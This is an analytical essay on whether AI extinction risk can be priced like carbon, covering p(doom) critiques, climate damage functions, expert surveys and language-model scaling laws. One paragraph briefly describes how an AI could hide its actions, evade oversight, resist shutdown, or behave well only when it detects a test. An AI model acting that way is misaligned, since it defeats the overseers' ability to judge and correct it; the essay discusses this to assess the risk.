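One of their arguments proves less than the others. They write that even a forecaster with a good model must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and no model can calculate that chance, so the final figure is always a guess. This is also true of ECS, since Sherwood and colleagues relied on judgement when they widened their final range. But guessing moves the limits of ECS by only a few tenths of a degree, while the entire probability of AI extinction has to be guessed.

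### Why a state needs reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that acts on a forecast owes people an explanation, which it can give only if the forecaster has supplied one. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for an explanation is greater when a policy is burdensome and when some people bear much more of the burden than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

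Officials would have to justify a damage tax to the companies that pay it. If a company disputes a carbon tax, they can show it death records from 40 countries, but for an AI tax derived from p(doom), they can only say that some well-informed people thought the figure was about right. The tax would also rise and fall with that figure. At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, and at 0.01% it is 800,000.

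Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such calculations push governments towards drastic measures. Even a 1% risk seems enough to justify halting AI development, and almost any probability seems enough if the loss includes everyone who might ever have been born. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists, because the reward is infinite.

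Their principle works less well when the people at risk are outsiders. If developers expose everyone to a danger of unknown size, a government that allows this is also acting on a controversial belief, that the danger is acceptable, which the people exposed could reasonably reject. A tax is also milder than the bans Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, since a company can pay it and carry on, but officials would still have to explain why the rate is not a hundred times higher or lower.

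### The 10% estimate of September 2026

The question moved from specialist blogs to the news on 8 September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence. Coxon wrote in a post, which Scribner reported, that no other human activity was as dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), then wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%.

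According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger considered current risks low, and his 10% estimate applied to a future without proper safeguards. Readers could easily miss these qualifications or confuse the 10% with an older, much higher figure. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, noted that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two numbers needn't conflict, because the earlier one had no ten-year limit and existential risk can include outcomes short of extinction, but they look like a change of mind to anyone who sees only the percentages.

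The writer Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects to the percentage itself. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, she calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and estimates of the risk of dying in a plane crash draw on a century of flights. For AI extinction, she argues, an agreed method wouldn't help, because forecasters would have nothing to put into the equations, so the public has to trust the forecaster rather than the method. Shendruk misdates Hubinger's forecast, giving 2030 as the deadline when Hubinger had said a decade. The error doesn't affect her argument, but it would matter for a tax rate, because a 10% risk over four years is much greater per year than the same risk over ten.

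Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a similar case from the technology industry's side. He writes that epidemiologists in the COVID debates had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms to draw on. He wants AI researchers to keep warning people and explaining how things could go wrong, but without giving percentages. Gold also complains that Hubinger and Coxon are young and narrowly trained. Their inexperience matters less, because no researcher has observed an AI extinction.

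Tim Harford's objection goes further. Tetlock's cure for vague forecasts was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction. He also doubts that a correct number would be much use. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have misled them, because they hadn't asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a correct p(doom) would be a flawed basis for a tax because it wouldn't identify which systems or activities produce the danger.

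Even people who estimate the risk often say their numbers are unreliable. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put it at 10 to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. In late November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, took issue with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose estimates run from one in five to one in three. The critics have a good case that these numbers are not measurements, but the risk could still be large, and better research might one day produce a measurement.

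### Why there may be no fixed quantity

The more radical claim is that there is nothing stable to measure. The climate's response to carbon dioxide existed before anyone estimated it, and the IPCC's estimates don't change it. The risk from AI depends partly on designs that nobody has built yet and on decisions by developers and governments, which forecasts can influence.

Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, raised this problem for climate forecasts. They call human behaviour "reflexive" when information about the future influences it, and consider such behaviour largely intractable for forecasters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 1% if they impose strict safeguards, which they do whenever the official forecast is above 5%. Any official forecast will then be wrong,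 because a forecast above 5% lowers the risk to 1%, while a forecast of 5% or less leaves it at 20%.

A correct forecast can exist if the government reacts more gradually. If the risk is 20% without a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads to enough precaution to remove one point of risk, then a forecast of 10% is correct, because publishing it lowers the risk to 10%. But that 10% depends on the government's reactions as well as on the technology, so it could change after an election.

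A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate economists can compare a policy with a fairly clear case in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them good products. Nobody expects capabilities to advance while safety stands still. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here, which seems too strong. A company's commercial interest in control may be weaker than the public's interest, so economists could at least try to estimate the effect of precautions beyond those that companies would take anyway, though they would still have to guess what companies would do.

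The systems might also adapt. Scribner lists abilities an AI would need to improve greatly before humanity could lose control of it, including hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The same abilities would make evidence about how dangerous the system is unreliable. If a system behaves well in a test because it has detected the test, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe.

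### Separating choices from responses

Climate forecasts are reflexive too, since future warming depends on how much people emit after they hear the warnings. Climate researchers disagreed in *Nature* about how to handle this kind of uncertainty. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people who want to combat warming must first work out how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the possible outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one.

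Dessai and Hulme saw room for a compromise that combines scenarios with conditional probabilities. Scientists describe several paths that emissions might take and work out the probable warming on each. ECS is what makes this possible, because the same value applies to every path. In principle the probability of an AI catastrophe divides in the same way:

p = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe, given the scenario).

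A scenario would specify what companies build, how they deploy it and which safeguards they use. Officials could leave the choice of scenario to politics and base a price on how much one more unit of AI activity raises the probability of catastrophe within a given scenario.

This works only if the second factor, the response, stays roughly constant across scenarios, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. A scenario cannot list every relevant choice. If it leaves out how operators react to the first signs of trouble, the response still depends on human behaviour, but including every such reaction comes close to stating whether the catastrophe happens and leaves hardly any response to estimate. The response may also change with new AI designs. Physics helps scientists correct ECS for a colder or warmer climate, but nobody has a theory of how the danger from AI changes when developers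 train models in a new way.

The split is more promising for some dangers than for others. Scribner describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. If terrorists used AI to help them make and release a known pathogen, scientists could study its spread using biology and past outbreaks, which Gold contrasts with AI extinction. At least the last part of that path therefore has a response that scientists can study. Today, they can't study such a response for any part of a path in which people lose control to a system unlike any existing one.

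Forecasters could try to estimate the response directly, by asking how likely a catastrophe is if governments adopt some policy. Automated forecasters have made such questions easy to ask. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as those about the effect of a policy.

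Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead about causes. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The forecast may be right because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, rather than because they harm it. Similarly, catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where governments regulate AI strictly, because they do so when they see danger coming. A tax based on that correlation would discourage rules that reduce the risk.

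Forecasters would have to estimate the effect of one change while holding everything else constant, and Alexander describes a test of whether AI systems can do this. The institute has them forecast games of *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. EPA does something like this when it runs its climate model with and without an extra pulse of emissions. It can trust the comparison because scientists have tested the model's physics against the real climate. AI researchers have no comparable model of society where they could add one training run and count the extra catastrophes.

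So the response half may exist, but only for a particular kind of system under particular safeguards. An estimate of it could go out of date when the system or the safeguards change, whereas ECS estimates stay useful for decades.

### Whether a government can avoid choosing a number

Refusing to state a probability doesn't keep probability out of the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cost the world $80 billion, and a government values the loss of everyone alive at $8 quadrillion, which is $1 million a person. The rule passes a cost-benefit test if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

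$80 billion / $8 quadrillion = 0.001 percentage points.

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive has acted as if the reduction were smaller than that, even if no official has mentioned a probability. But its decision isn't evidence of how large it thinks the total risk is, because it might think extinction quite likely and the rule useless.

Hickman (2024) makes this reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and they recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates". Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times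 too high for the label, which would put their own limit for optimism near 0.015%.

Hickman also argues that numbers help people find out where they disagree. In her example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off US electricity for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second already expects such an attack and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

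The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said "very unlikely" throughout.

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) defends probabilities for one-off events on similar grounds. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. Alexander infers that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much is known about it, which people can ask about separately. He adds that someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it destroys the world at 50%, and that most people who reject that figure do so because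 they know relevant facts, such as how rarely technologies destroy worlds.

This is a good defence of talking in probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it, but it gives little help with setting a price. Officials who set a tax need to know how far the figure might move when somebody learns more, and by Alexander's own account the figure doesn't contain that information. The 50% is also less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. Somebody who knows nothing about three possibilities (AI destroys the world, harms it badly or does neither) would give destruction a probability of one-third. Sherwood and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose a prior for ECS, but they had enough evidence to limit how much the choice mattered.

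The critics answer that governments can act sensibly without settling on a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Smith and Stern (2011) made a similar argument about the climate. They said policymakers can act rationally even when climate science can't provide probabilities, and should ask whether the risks they know about already favour acting now. Individuals often act without a settled probability too. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were high.

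Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high risk estimate. In their view, these people must justify the estimate, including against the suspicion that it is inflated, while the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk can be addressed later. This is a defensible political view, but it is not evidence about AI. In practice, it treats an unknown risk as negligible whenever the proposed policy is restrictive. Another commenter on their essay replied that an uncertain risk could be high as well as low, and that governments should also check whether their policies would help if it is high.

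Some policies can pass both checks. A duty to report serious accidents with AI costs little if the danger is small and is valuable if it is large. A corrective tax cannot be robust to both possibilities, because its rate depends directly on the disputed size of the risk. If one estimate of the extra risk from a training run is a hundred times another, the tax based on it will also be a hundred times higher.

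## The view that the climate price is loosely anchored too

Estimates of the social cost of carbon (SCC) also vary widely. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020, and the middle 90% differ by a factor of about a hundred. The median is $39 a tonne, but some very high estimates raise the mean to $132. Governments have used prices from this literature for years, so a hundredfold disagreement can't by itself disqualify a price on AI risk.

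Some people conclude that carbon and AI differ only in degree. Several kinds of evidence narrow the plausible range of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), but the damage function, the next step in the calculation, rests on much weaker evidence, especially at high temperatures. Good physics in one step can't make the final price reliable if the next step is mostly guesswork.

### Damage functions at high warming

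The SCC comes from integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified climate with a simplified economy. The economist Robert Pindyck made the best-known case against these models, calling them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). He objected partly that ECS was poorly known, since the studies available then implied about a 5% chance that it was above 7°C. Sherwood and colleagues have since answered much of that objection, with a 95th percentile of 4.7°C in their main calculation. But Pindyck thought damage functions were in a far worse state, because economists had almost no results to base them on.

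In DICE, the model that William Nordhaus developed, the share of output left after T degrees of warming is

1 / (1 + aT + bT²).

Economic theory provides neither this formula nor the values of a and b. According to Pindyck, modellers usually choose values that make 2°C of warming cost 1 or 2% of output and 3 or 4°C cost 2 to 4%, because those figures match common opinion. Nordhaus defended his numbers by citing an IPCC estimate that 4°C would cost 1 to 5% of output. The IPCC had taken that estimate from a survey of several such models.

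The choice of damage formula matters little at 2°C of warming but a lot at 6°C. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a proposal by Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate catastrophes, to add a term with a high exponent so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of output. The table below compares a simple quadratic, 1 / (1 + 0.00227T²), with an illustrative formula of Weitzman's kind, which adds 0.00000328T⁷ to the denominator.

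| Warming | Output lost, quadratic | Output lost, with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.90% | 0.94% |
| 3°C | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 6°C | 7.6% | 50% |

The difference in the first row is too small for any realistic measurement of the economy to detect, so data from a world 2°C warmer would not rule out either formula. Pindyck therefore considers it meaningless to put 5°C or 7°C into a damage function.

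Pindyck still sees a case for cutting emissions, as a kind of insurance against a catastrophe. In the 2013 paper, he is sympathetic to a carbon tax at the official rate of the time as a starting point. But he says that estimates of a catastrophe's probability would have to be rough and subjective, like Cold War estimates of the chance of nuclear war.

### Pindyck's survey of experts

Pindyck repeated the critique in 2017 and also tried the alternative. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018, published in a journal in 2019) reports a survey of researchers whose work was among the most-cited tenth of recent publications on climate change in five research fields. Pindyck emailed 6,833 of them in the spring of 2016. The questionnaire asked for the probability that climate change would leave world output in 2066 at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% lower than it would otherwise be. It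 also asked what growth rate of emissions would practically rule out a loss of 20% or more, and what discount rate to use. Respondents did not have to explain how the losses would come about.

The price is then an average:

SCC = value today of avoiding the worst losses / total emissions that must be cut to avoid them.

Pindyck illustrates this with an imaginary expert who sees a 9% chance of losing at least 20% of output and expects an average loss of 5%. Without the worst outcomes, the average loss would be 2.3%. At a discount rate of 4%, avoiding the extra loss is worth about $89 trillion. If that requires emissions to shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, the discounted total of the cuts is 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing the $89 trillion by this total gives a price of $81 a tonne.

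The real experts were more pessimistic. The probability curves Pindyck fitted to their answers implied about a 26% chance of losing at least a fifth of world output by 2066. The price depended heavily on which experts he included and, to a lesser extent, on the curve's probability of extreme losses.

| Respondents | SCC, thin-tailed curve | SCC, fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| All 534 | $209 | $295 |
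| The 230 more confident in their probabilities | $108 | $138 |
| The 212 left after removing more outliers | $67 | $86 |

Individual experts disagreed even more. About a third of their answers implied a price below $100 a tonne and a few implied more than $1,000, even though Pindyck used the same discount rate for everyone. He declined to give a single social cost of carbon and left readers to decide whose expertise deserved more weight.

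The survey has serious weaknesses, most of which Pindyck acknowledges. It took about ten minutes and allowed no follow-up questions. Only about 9% of the people contacted gave usable answers, and they may have been the ones with the strongest opinions. Some may have overstated the danger to influence policy. Random mistakes could also push the price up, because someone who thinks a disaster has a 2% chance can err upwards by much more than 2 percentage points but can't give an answer below zero.

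This kind of survey looks a lot like asking experts for their p(doom), and Pindyck's defence of it would apply to AI as well. A modeller who chooses a damage function is also giving an expert opinion, but complicated equations make that opinion look like knowledge. A survey at least shows how much the experts disagree.

The method also avoids asking for a marginal effect. Pindyck accepts that no expert could say what one tonne of carbon dioxide will do over a century, so he asks about one very large change and divides by its size. Somebody could try the same with AI, by asking how likely a catastrophe is and how far companies would have to cut their use of computing power to prevent it. But the climate experts largely agreed on the size of the cut, with most saying that emissions would have to shrink by about 2% a year. They all knew that carbon dioxide causes warming and that lower emissions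 reduce it, so the survey benefited from the physics in climate models even though it was designed to bypass them. AI researchers have no such shared knowledge about how much less computing would make a catastrophe unlikely, or whether less computing would help at all.

### Estimating damage from the weather

Economists can't compare Norway with Nigeria to find out what heat does to an economy, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. They compare each place with itself in hotter and cooler years instead. A typical equation is

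growth in region i in year t = f(weather) + regional constant + constant for the year + noise.

The regional constant accounts for any lasting feature of a place, such as its institutions, and the constant for the year accounts for events that affect everyone, such as a global recession. That leaves unusual weather, which is more or less random, so if growth tends to fall in unusually hot years, heat is the likely cause. Researchers estimate f from thousands of such comparisons and apply it to the temperatures that climate models project.

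That last step requires two extrapolations. The first is from the effects of a hot year to those of a hotter climate. These may differ because people may adapt to lasting heat by installing air conditioning or planting different crops, while other harms may build up over decades. The second is to future temperatures that may be higher than any in the data. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture* estimates farm losses at 1, 2 and 3°C of warming, but its emissions scenario reaches 4°C. For warming above 3°C, it continues the line from those three points or fits a curve through them. Pindyck objects that no dataset shows what happens to an economy in the 20 or 50 years after a 5°C rise.

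Even without such extrapolation, details of the method can noticeably change the result. In their November 2026 paper *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner used data from 1,659 regions to study a common shortcut, which raises the temperature of every day in the year by the same amount. Warming differs between seasons, and allowing for this lowered their estimate of annual growth around mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, about 16% of the damage estimated with the shortcut.

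A bigger disagreement is about whether heat lowers the level of output or its rate of growth. Suppose a permanent rise in temperature makes output 0.2% lower in its first year. If heat affects only the level, output stays 0.2% below its old path. If heat cuts growth from 2% to 1.8% a year, the losses compound, and after 80 years output is about 15% lower:

1 − (1.018 / 1.02)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.15.

The two theories predict the same thing for a hot year but differ about the years after it. If heat affects only the level of output, the economy catches up once the weather returns to normal, so growth is briefly faster than usual. If the loss is permanent, there is no rebound. A rebound spread over several years is hard to distinguish from other changes in the economy. Pindyck found growth effects more plausible, partly because money spent on coping with heat isn't available for research and investment. He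 also cited a study of 136 countries over 50 years that found effects on growth but not on levels. In the literature that Moore and colleagues reviewed, the highest tenth of SCC estimates had about eight times the odds of including this kind of lasting damage.

### The retracted Nature study

In April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz offered a way to avoid this dispute in *The economic commitment of climate change*. They used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how long the effect of weather on growth lasts, rather than assuming that it disappears at once or continues forever. They concluded that the world would lose 19% of its income within 26 years whatever happened to emissions, and that the loss would reach 62% by 2100 if emissions continued unabated. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that this was about three times as high as similar earlier estimates.

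*Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, August 2025) traced much of the result to Uzbekistan. The original team had taken the country's regional output for 1995 to 1999 from one source and for later years from another. They had converted the earlier figures at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains. This created a large false jump in output between 1999 and 2000. The usual statistical methods minimise squared errors, so a few extreme values can shift the whole estimate, and some of the false jump was counted as an effect of the weather. When the critics left Uzbekistan out, the estimated loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting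 Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

A second critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study had overstated how much information its data contained. Neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so 1,600 regions provide much less evidence than 1,600 independent observations would. Schötz said the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction for this.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth rates calculated across a change of source, added a control for long-run trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres. Their estimate of the mid-century loss fell only from 19% to 17%, but its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction, and the team planned to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the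 revision still ignored correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

A network of central banks and financial supervisors had used the study to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. Pielke (2025), who criticizes both the study and the banks' use of it, notes in *Too Big to Fail* that after Bearpark and colleagues' correction, its damage estimates are not statistically different from zero at any point this century. The corrected best estimate is still a loss of 23%, which would be enormous. Solomon Hsiang, one of the critics who found the error, said most people in the field had long considered even 20% extremely high.

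The episode supports the view that damages are loosely anchored, because five years of bad data from one country nearly tripled a global estimate. But outsiders found the mistake within 16 months because they could inspect the data and rerun the calculation. If someone's p(doom) of 30% came from a similar mistake, nobody else could find it that way.

### What makes SCC estimates differ

Moore and colleagues also worked out which assumptions account for the differences between published estimates.

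| Assumption | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Choice of model, and allowance for model uncertainty | 24% |
| Whether damages persist or slow growth | 13% |
| The physical climate, including ECS | 7% |
| Parameters of the damage function | 6% |
| Everything else | About 25% |

The table measures how much researchers vary their assumptions, not how uncertain those assumptions are, so the fact that ECS is only part of the 7% doesn't show that it matters little. If every study used an ECS of 3°C, its share would be zero even if 3°C were wrong. The share is also low partly because the evidence leaves researchers little freedom to choose a value, as a good anchor should. The 24% for choice of model also includes some disagreement about damages, since the main models have different damage functions.

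Studies that deliberately vary the climate find that it matters more. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) ran a version of DICE with many simulated climates that fit past observations and the IPCC's ranges. Physical uncertainty alone made the SCC vary fivefold between the 5th and 95th percentiles in a scenario where warming temporarily exceeds 1.5°C. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (Bjordal, Storelvmo and Smith, 2021) found that climate sensitivity and damage per degree contributed about equally to uncertainty in the global total. It used climate models with very different sensitivities, some of which may be less plausible than others, so it probably overstates the role of ECS. Still, the remaining uncertainty comes from the physics as well as the economics.

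The choice of damage estimate can change the climate price greatly even when climate sensitivity is held constant. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (2022) combined 69 published damage estimates with one scenario, one discount rate and an ECS of 3°C. The resulting prices ranged from −$355 to $587 per tonne of carbon, or about −$97 to $160 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A negative price means that more warming would be beneficial overall. The range is wider than most economists would defend, because each price depends on a single estimate that may have been made for a small amount of warming. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* compared only two widely used damage functions, and switching between them changed the SCC by slightly more than a factor of three. On one temperature path, changing the discount rate moved the SCC from $84 to $910.

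Better evidence has shifted the price less than ethical and financial choices have. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, started with DICE's price of $44 and replaced the model's parts one at a time. New climate and economic projections, together with a new discounting method, raised the price to $59. New damage functions for deaths, farming, energy use and sea-level rise raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% then raised it to $185, so this last step accounts for 74% of the dollar increase. Its share is so large partly because it came last and multiplied the effects of the earlier changes. In proportional terms, each of the first two steps raised the price by about a third, and the last multiplied it by 2.3.

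Discounting matters less for the comparison with AI, because anyone pricing a future AI catastrophe also has to choose a discount rate. The damage function is the better parallel, because in both cases someone has to estimate how much harm an unfamiliar situation would do.

### Why a good central estimate may not be enough

Weitzman raised a deeper doubt about what an anchor can achieve. A price depends on the expected loss, which weights every possible outcome by its probability:

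expected loss = sum over all T of (probability of T) × (damage at T).

Evidence can fix the middle of the distribution of warming while leaving most of the expected damage undetermined. Suppose the chance of exceeding a given level of warming falls to an eighth each time the level doubles. If damage rises with the square of warming, it quadruples with each doubling, so each hotter band contributes half as much as the one before and the total is finite. If damage rises with the fourth power, it grows sixteenfold with each doubling, so each hotter band contributes twice as much as the one before and the total has no limit. We could not determine which case we are in by learning more about what happens around 3°C.

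Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the problem remains even as people learn more. They have only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes vary, so they must allow for the chance that the true variation is larger than it looks. That makes the tail fatter, so extreme values stay likely enough to dominate the expected loss. Warming can't destroy more than 100% of output, so analysts can always cap the loss, but the price then depends on the money value they put on losing everything.

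Pindyck's survey shows the problem on a smaller scale. The thin-tailed and fat-tailed curves fit the experts' answers almost equally well, yet the fat-tailed curve gives a price about 40% higher. Pindyck cautions elsewhere that a fat tail doesn't by itself make cutting emissions more valuable, since that also depends on the size of the damage and people's attitude to risk. But if knowing ECS fairly well can't bound the expected climate loss, an AI equivalent of ECS might not bound the expected loss from AI either.

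### Climate damages that people can already observe

The best reply to the claim that carbon and AI are alike is that climate damage has already begun, so researchers can measure it. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) describes an exceptionally hot and dry summer in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, when low rivers slowed shipping, heat made workers less productive and drought reduced harvests. Each effect has its own research literature. Scientists can also estimate how much climate change worsened a past event, such as the 2021 flash floods in western Germany, though they have to work out what would have happened without climate change. The results vary considerably with the method.

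Repeated measurement has changed the price. Pindyck complained in 2013 that damage functions had little to do with detailed studies of farming and mortality. Rennert and colleagues built theirs from such studies. At a 2% discount rate, deaths from extreme temperatures account for $90 of their $185 price (5–95% range $39 to $165), and farming accounts for $84 (−$23 to $263). Replacing these functions with two global ones from literature reviews changed the total by only −18% to +11%. This agreement is encouraging, but the reviews are not fully independent because they cover some of the same kinds of research.

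Researchers also keep finding damage that earlier estimates left out. Nordqvist (2026), in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, reports a study of how heat reduces workers' productivity, an effect that climate models often omit. An addition that large shows how incomplete the total is, but people can check the added amount against what happens in hot workplaces.

None of this tests the damage function at 5 or 6°C. Better data at one or two degrees of warming can correct mistakes about damage in that range, but both formulas in the earlier table still fit. Pindyck suspected that the economic effect of high warming might be unknowable, and the newer studies don't show otherwise. Damage per degree is also less stable than ECS, because it falls when people adapt and can change as economies do.

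The parallel with AI is therefore strongest for the catastrophic part of the carbon price. In another of Pindyck's worked examples, preventing all climate damage is worth $124 a tonne when there is a 9% chance of losing at least a fifth of output, and $55 when that chance is zero. The $69 difference depends on the same kind of judgement as p(doom), so people who accept it in a carbon price can't reject an AI price merely because it uses elicited probabilities. But the other $55 reflects ordinary losses, which economists can measure and use to correct their estimates. A price on AI catastrophe has no comparable part because it covers only the catastrophe.

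## The view that measured capabilities can supply the anchor

AI companies constantly measure their systems, and some of the measurements follow regular patterns. People looking for a counterpart to equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) tend to start with these measurements. If a tax falls on training compute, dp/dx has two factors, and developers can measure the first, which is how much capability increases with added compute. Forecasters would then only have to judge how much a known gain in capability changes the risk, which is a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone.

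### How loss depends on compute

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how they score the predictions. They give the model the words "I really like", for example, and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". A probability of 50% scores 0.69 and a probability of 25% scores 1.39, so lower scores are better. The average score over all the tokens in the test text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens.

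Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the regularity that made this number famous. Loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, and the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In its simplest form, the scaling law for compute is

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and researchers fit a and b to the results of training runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 2.00 falls to 1.78, and another tenfold increase takes it to 1.59. A company can train a series of small models, draw the line through them, and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

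In this formula, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, about 3.4% if b is 0.05, much as each doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same number of degrees of warming. So b is a response coefficient that researchers can estimate without relying on anyone's opinion.

But b has much less theory behind it than ECS does. Mircea (2025) notes in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that scaling laws predict the loss but give limited insight into the mechanism that produces it. When developers change how they train models, they have to fit the curve again to learn whether b has changed.

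### The break in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published losses that companies normally keep secret and argued, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Two days later the evaluation group METR analysed the data, which covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

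A scaling law would suggest the opposite. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss falls by a constant percentage each year, so the yearly drop should slowly shrink.

OpenAI plotted the loss against time, so the break doesn't show that the law failed. Testing the law requires a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which Raschka would like to see. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that was already available. If so, the inputs jumped and the law may still hold.

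The measurement might also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but points out that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which inflates their results on a test that uses code. This last worry looks minor, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 publicly downloadable models and found that the results hardly changed between code, web pages and other text.

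Even if gw is right, a tax on compute has the problem that better methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made it about 44 times as efficient. Under a constant charge per FLOP, the tax on the same capability would have fallen to about one forty-fourth of its 2019 level by 2025.

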